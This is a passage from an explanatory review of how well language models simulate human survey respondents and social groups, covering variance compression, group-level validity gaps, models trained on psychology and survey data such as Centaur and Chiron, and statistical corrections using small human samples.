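The excess settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5, five times what a test of single messages would find.

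Newer studies also find too little conflict in simulated groups. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, used a better-matched baseline. They gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 thirty turns from a real meeting or debate, had them write the next thirty, and compared these with what people actually said next. The models produced far fewer interruptions, misunderstandings, evasive answers and similar behaviours. When told to include them as often as people do, the models produced too many. Another model counted the behaviours and was unreliable on some of them, so the totals are approximate. In one check, it found 12 interruptions where human annotators found about 33.

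*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of the messages from simulated users of AI agents, and in 19.9% of those from human users. Asking the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the resulting errors.

The evidence on similarity is less consistent. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that simulated users often had more uniform styles than people but more varied content. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that even simple prompts can produce group discussions that pass as human, although some readers noticed the politeness and excessive agreement, so a discussion that passes can still misrepresent how often people disagree.

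### Do correct individuals make a correct group?

Correcting each simulated person first may not be enough to correct the group's results. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) examine why in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review first posted in 2025. Errors in individual behaviour can pass through interactions and produce group results that look plausible but have the wrong causes. They call this the micro-to-macro validity gap.

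Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, prove that a model can match how often individuals choose each action and still get the group result wrong. In their example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. The first player always repeats the original choice. If the second player can't see that choice, both repeat their own and succeed half the time. If the second player can see it, a human copies it, which raises the success rate to 100%, while the model picks the opposite, which lowers it to zero. In every round, each player, human or model, still chooses 1 half the time, so the model would score perfectly on a test that only counted choices.

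A simulated group would behave like a real one if its members responded as real people do to everything the others might do, under the same rules. The proof doesn't rule out this stricter kind of correctness, but a questionnaire can't test it because it covers only a few of the situations a group can create.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) placed agents in groups of 24. The agents met in random pairs, remembered their last five meetings, and gained points when both chose the same name from a list of letters. With two names to choose from, agents with no memories showed no significant preference, but groups still settled on one name more often than the other. The bias appeared by the third meeting, when agents had begun to respond differently to equivalent histories of success and failure. In *Group size effects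 and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), some groups even agreed on the word their members had initially disfavoured.

Some critics argued that the models were only repeating what they had learned about such games from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that some Llama groups abandoned an established convention for another without outside pressure. It also notes that the strength and direction of the bias depend on the model. The objection matters less for simulation, because a bias that comes from the training text distorts the result just as much.

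Variance compression is also a problem because some group outcomes depend on unusual people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join one rioter, another will join two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If everyone needed the average number of rioters, 49.5, before joining, nobody would start. Even replacing just the person who needs one other rioter with someone who needs two would leave a single rioter. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that a simulated group needs as much variety as the human population when the outcome depends on that variety.

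Current models have trouble using their information about people to simulate group behaviour. Zheng and colleagues asked eight models to predict whether a change in each of 30 classic social science experiments, such as a larger penalty, would raise or lower the outcome. They then had the same models play the participants. The score is the share of runs with an effect in the right direction minus the share with a reversed effect, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the two were equally common.

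| Model | Predicting the effect | Simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The models may have predicted well partly because their training data described the classic studies. But when GLM-5.3 received its own prediction before the simulation, its score rose only to 0.52, an increase that could be due to chance. Rewording the instruction that set up the roles produced scores from 0.22 to 0.59. Simulations also did worse when there were more steps between the change and the outcome, possibly because errors build up, though experiments with more steps may also be harder for other reasons.

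### Can the errors cancel?

As with simulated polls, a larger group averages out independent errors but not those from a shared default, and when one model plays everyone, many of the errors will be shared. Opposite errors can still cancel out and give the right total, but they may not cancel after the change that the researcher wants to study. In a hypothetical town, people help a stranger 80% of the time when others are watching and 40% when nobody is. Half of all encounters have witnesses, so people help 60% of the time overall. A model that helps 60% of the time in both situations gets the total right. If the town installs cameras everywhere, people will help 80% of the time, but the model will still predict 60%.

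A realistic group pattern is weak evidence that the individuals in the group are realistic. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024) found that 33,299 chatbots in a simulated online society formed communities around shared languages and, among those that mostly used English, around similar content. People also group with others like themselves. But bots could form the same communities just by responding most to posts like their own, without any of the other reasons people have for choosing their company.

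Taillandier and colleagues separate two ways in which errors can develop. They may grow as agents react to one another, in which case small changes at the start lead to very different results. Or all the agents may drift toward the model's default, so that repeated runs agree closely on the same wrong answer. The second kind is easier to miss, because a researcher who only checks whether the results are stable will find that they are. The review proposes tracking how much variety remains:

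loss of variety = 1 − (current variance / starting variance)

A value near 1 means that agents who began with different views now hold almost the same one. Real groups can also converge, so the value needs to be compared with results from human groups.

The review also proposes replacing the agents' choices with random draws in the same overall proportions, so that no choice responds to another. If the group result stays the same, the simulated conversations probably contributed nothing to it. In the coordination example, people and the model differed only in how the second player responded to the first. Random draws would succeed half the time there, while the model, which was shown its partner's choice, always failed.

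## Correcting simulated answers with human data

To correct simulated answers, researchers can train a model on human answers from earlier studies, or collect a small number of new ones and use them to adjust a simulated result. The prompts that reduced omission bias, by contrast, were not tuned to match human answers.

### Training a model on psychology experiments

Centaur is the best-known attempt at the first repair. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *Centaur*, a 2024 preprint followed by a journal version in 2025. They transcribed records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, into plain text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices but not the instructions around them. This training left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

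Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They also tried experiments that were not in the training data. The score is

score = −(1/n) Σ ln p(the choice the person made)

where p is the probability the model gave to that choice and n is the number of choices. Lower is better. The percentages in the table convert each score back into a typical probability.

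| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | Not tested |

Centaur did best in every row, but some of the new experiments were closer to its training data than others. The experiment in the second row replaced the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets. In the third, people chose among three options, and the training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was the only entirely new subject in the table, and Centaur scored poorly on it. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which has five options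 per question. If the experiment kept all five, assigning each an equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues also report good predictions for moral decisions and economic games that were not in the training data. But Centaur's answers changed too little when moral scenarios were reworded, and it scored below the ordinary Llama assistant on SimBench, so its training did not generalize to every kind of question.

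### What critics dispute about Centaur

According to the preprint, Centaur can predict and simulate what people do in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. These tasks differ because in prediction Centaur is given all of a person's choices so far and estimates the next one, while in simulation it has to produce the whole sequence itself. Suppose a person playing two slot machines repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that always copies the previous choice will predict 90% of this person's choices correctly, but if it has to make 100 choices on its own, it will never switch machines, while the person would switch about ten times.

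*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on three tasks and found that it predicted people's behaviour well, but that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from theirs. Binz and colleagues had also run simulations on three tasks and considered the results humanlike. At the least, Centaur's success as a simulator depends on the task or on which features of the behaviour researchers compare. This matters for surveys because a simulated respondent usually has to generate all the answers.

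Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the journal version softened this claim. Pirolli thinks the approach leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that matching people's choices does not show that a model reaches them as people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) summarises an objection by Bowers and colleagues that Centaur can behave in ways no person would, because human cognitive limits do not constrain it.

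These objections matter less to someone who only wants accurate answers, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* accepts that an opaque model could be a valuable synthetic participant. But without a theory of why Centaur succeeds, researchers can't tell in advance where it will fail.

### Training on surveys and published results

Centaur was trained mostly on laboratory tasks. In November 2026, Ye, Huo and colleagues released Chiron, described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained it on material closer to what social scientists simulate, including personality questionnaires, the World Values Survey, personal writing and 63 social science experiments. Few experimenters publish each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues generated artificial participants whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and treatment effects, and trained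 the model on those answers.

They tested Chiron on 15 other experiments. It got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of 42 comparisons. To measure the size of effects, they used a standard measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation

As with the ratings of imaginary families, variance compression makes effects look larger on this scale. Chiron's estimates of d were off by 0.224 on average, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general-purpose models.

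Much of that improvement probably comes from a more realistic spread of answers, since Ye and colleagues trained the model to reproduce one. The remaining error is large for social science, where many studies look for correlations between 0.1 and 0.35, or values of d between about 0.2 and 0.75. Chiron's average error is as big as a small effect. It also predicted only 50% of individuals' withheld answers, compared with 39% to 42% for the general-purpose models. Simulated participants can match published averages without combining their answers as real people do, so Chiron's samples may be less reliable for finding out who holds which views.

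### Adjusting an estimate with a small human sample

The second repair leaves the model alone and measures its error. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults would report a close friend for stealing from their employer. The researcher asks 400 people and has a model answer as each of them, using their profiles. The model also answers as 40,000 other people from the same population. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic estimator:

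estimate = (model's average over the large sample) + (average human-minus-model difference in the pairs)

If the model says that 70% of the large sample would report the friend, while in the 400 pairs the figures are 50% for the people and 68% for the model, then

estimate = 0.70 + (0.50 − 0.68) = 0.52

For the 400 people, the model gave 68% and the human answers gave 50%, so the model was 18 points too high. The researcher subtracts 18 points from the model's 70% for the wider population, which gives 52%. This is slightly higher than the 50% found among the 400 because the model's lower figure for them suggests that they were, by chance, slightly less willing to report a friend than the wider population.

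The correction removes the model's average error however large it is. But it doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate, because a poor model adds noise of its own. As Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show, when the large sample is very big, the basic method beats the human sample alone only if

variance of the model's answers < 2 × covariance of human and model answers

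The covariance measures how much the two sets of answers rise and fall together. In the example, if human and model answers have a correlation of 0.4 across people, the variance is about 0.22 and twice the covariance is about 0.19. The condition fails, so the estimate of 52% is only as precise as one from about 360 people, and the researcher would have got a more precise estimate from the human answers alone.

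A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's answers a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over the large sample − model's average in the pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight in the example is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 50.9%. With the best weight and many model answers, the estimate is as precise as one from a larger human sample:

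effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between human and model answers.

| Correlation | What 400 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.4 | 476 |
| 0.6 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 4.5, or the researcher could keep the original precision with 336 people instead of 400. The formula needs a model that predicts which person will give which answer. The near-perfect correlations for moral ratings in an earlier section compared average ratings across scenarios, so they don't imply the gains at the bottom of the table. In one large set of studies, the average correlation for digital twins was only about 0.2.

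### How much the adjustment has helped in practice

In 2025, Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed applying this method to simulated participants, in what they call a mixed subjects design. Before a study begins, the design helps a researcher choose the best combination of people and cheaper simulated answers for a given budget. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the design was applied to moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Another team added simulated answers to 100 human ones in two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

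The formula for averages gives a rough idea of why the gain was so small. A rise to 11,275 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and at that correlation even an unlimited supply of model answers would have raised the effective sample size to only about 11,400. Better models should help, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people's own inconsistency limits the gain. The same person often answers the same question differently on another day, and no model can predict that variation.

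In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka describe replacing people with simulated participants as unreliable. They study using model predictions in randomised experiments as additional measurements alongside human answers.

### What the adjustment assumes

The 400 people must come from the same population as the large sample. If they are all university students, the correction shows how wrong the model is about students. The researcher must also have the same profile information for everyone, because the model needs it to answer.

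The correction also requires that the model was not trained on the 400 people's answers. Song and colleagues call using the same answers for both training and correction double-dipping. A model trained on those answers will make unusually small errors on them, so the correction will be too small and the margin of error too narrow. A researcher can still combine training and correction by training the model on some people's answers and measuring its error on the others', then swapping the two groups. If training raises the correlation, the correction becomes more useful.

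Applying one correction to everyone can leave errors within groups. Suppose half of the 400 people are Democrats and half are Republicans, and the model is 10 points too high for Democrats and 26 points too high for Republicans. Subtracting the average error of 18 points leaves Democrats 8 points too low and Republicans 8 points too high. A separate correction for each party would remove these errors. Another method, which Hullman and colleagues attribute to Ludwig and colleagues, fits a statistical model to predict the error from people's characteristics, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer.

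Both solutions need enough people from every group. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method helps only if the absolute correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.05 for 400 people but 0.24 for 20, so a model with a correlation of 0.2 would make an estimate for a group of 20 less precise. If the human sample includes nobody from a group, the researcher has no measured error to subtract and can only assume that the model is as wrong about that group as about the others.

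A correction measured on one question can increase a model's error on another question that people have not answered. Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was stricter than people about tax cheating but, outside the West, more accepting of the death penalty, suicide and prostitution. A correction measured on tax cheating would make the model's answers more accepting, which would increase its error on the other three topics outside the West.

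### Why repeating a simulation is no substitute

Running the simulation again costs much less than recruiting people, and results that stay the same can look trustworthy. But in the basic method, when the large sample and the pairs are independent,

variance of the estimate = (variance of model answers)/N + (variance of the human-minus-model difference)/n

where N is the number of model answers and n the number of pairs. More simulated answers shrink only the first term. Without any pairs, nothing in the calculation measures the model's bias.

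A study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr shows that survey answers can be stable but far from accurate. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that they repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Together, the data contained 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables. The researchers checked how consistently the human and synthetic samples each reproduced their own results from wave to wave.

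| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Model generates a batch of respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Model generates respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Model first creates varied personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best procedure made the simulated samples almost as stable as the human ones. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly every procedure, and the more elaborate procedures improved agreement much less than they improved stability. Random differences between human samples can't explain the mismatch, because the human samples agreed well with one another. A company that ran the simulation three times and collected no human data would have had good reason to call its results reliable, and could not have discovered that they were wrong. Across the simulated samples, demographics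 and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, but product perceptions and the relationships between variables were less so.

### The dispute over proper use

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, which look for problems in a design before recruiting people, and for exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing. False leads do less harm in exploratory research than in a study meant to settle a question. The researchers expect more ambitious uses to follow, eventually including complete studies that would be impossible with people, such as a trial of a large-scale government policy.

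The strongest evidence that Anthis and colleagues offer is a test of GPT-4 by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 survey experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' effects, after an adjustment for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the studies for which they had made forecasts. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a researcher would most want help with. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge this important gap.

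Schröder and colleagues consider language models fundamentally unreliable and want researchers to validate them against human responses "for every new application". They also cite an argument by Harding and colleagues that this requirement makes simulation pointless, since anyone who has collected the human data could use it instead. Statistical adjustment partly answers this objection, because 400 human answers combined with a moderately good model are more informative than the 400 alone. But when the gain is only about 13%, many researchers may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

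Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploration but reject the common practice of showing that a model matches people in one study and then using it without adjustment in the next. Even high accuracy does not justify this, because the remaining errors may be concentrated in one group or condition. In a demonstration they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was biased by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

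Simulations may also be unreliable for exploratory research. In a study of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, 10 of which are true. At those rates, a simulation would support about 8 of the true ideas and 75 of the false ones. Only about 10% of the supported ideas would be true, the same share as before the simulation. These are the highest rates reported, and ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect might work better than counting significant results. Still, the calculation weakens the claim that simulations are safe to use for exploration. Simulated pilot studies are better supported as a way to find confusing questions, which GPT-5 predicted well in Dillion and colleagues' tests.

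Taillandier and colleagues set different standards for different uses. They see high value in using language models for educational games and role-play, where a plausible character is enough. They accept exploration if any pattern found survives new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model, and if evidence could prove it wrong. For research into causes, they would allow language models only as limited parts of a simulation whose other rules are explicit. They think current methods don't support precise forecasts, such as those of election results. The survey on meat alternatives shows that a simulation can pass a stability test and still disagree with people, so meeting their conditions for exploration doesn't establish accuracy.

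Researchers disagree mainly about whether a model that succeeds in one study can be trusted in a similar one. Anthis and colleagues think it can, at least for exploratory work in the same area, while Schröder and colleagues think each application needs its own test. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton that makes the question easier to answer. The researcher first lists every scenario of interest, such as 1,000 versions of a moral dilemma, and then tests a random selection of them on people. Because the selection is random, the model's error on the tested scenarios gives a fair estimate of its average error on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate does not extend to scenarios outside the list.
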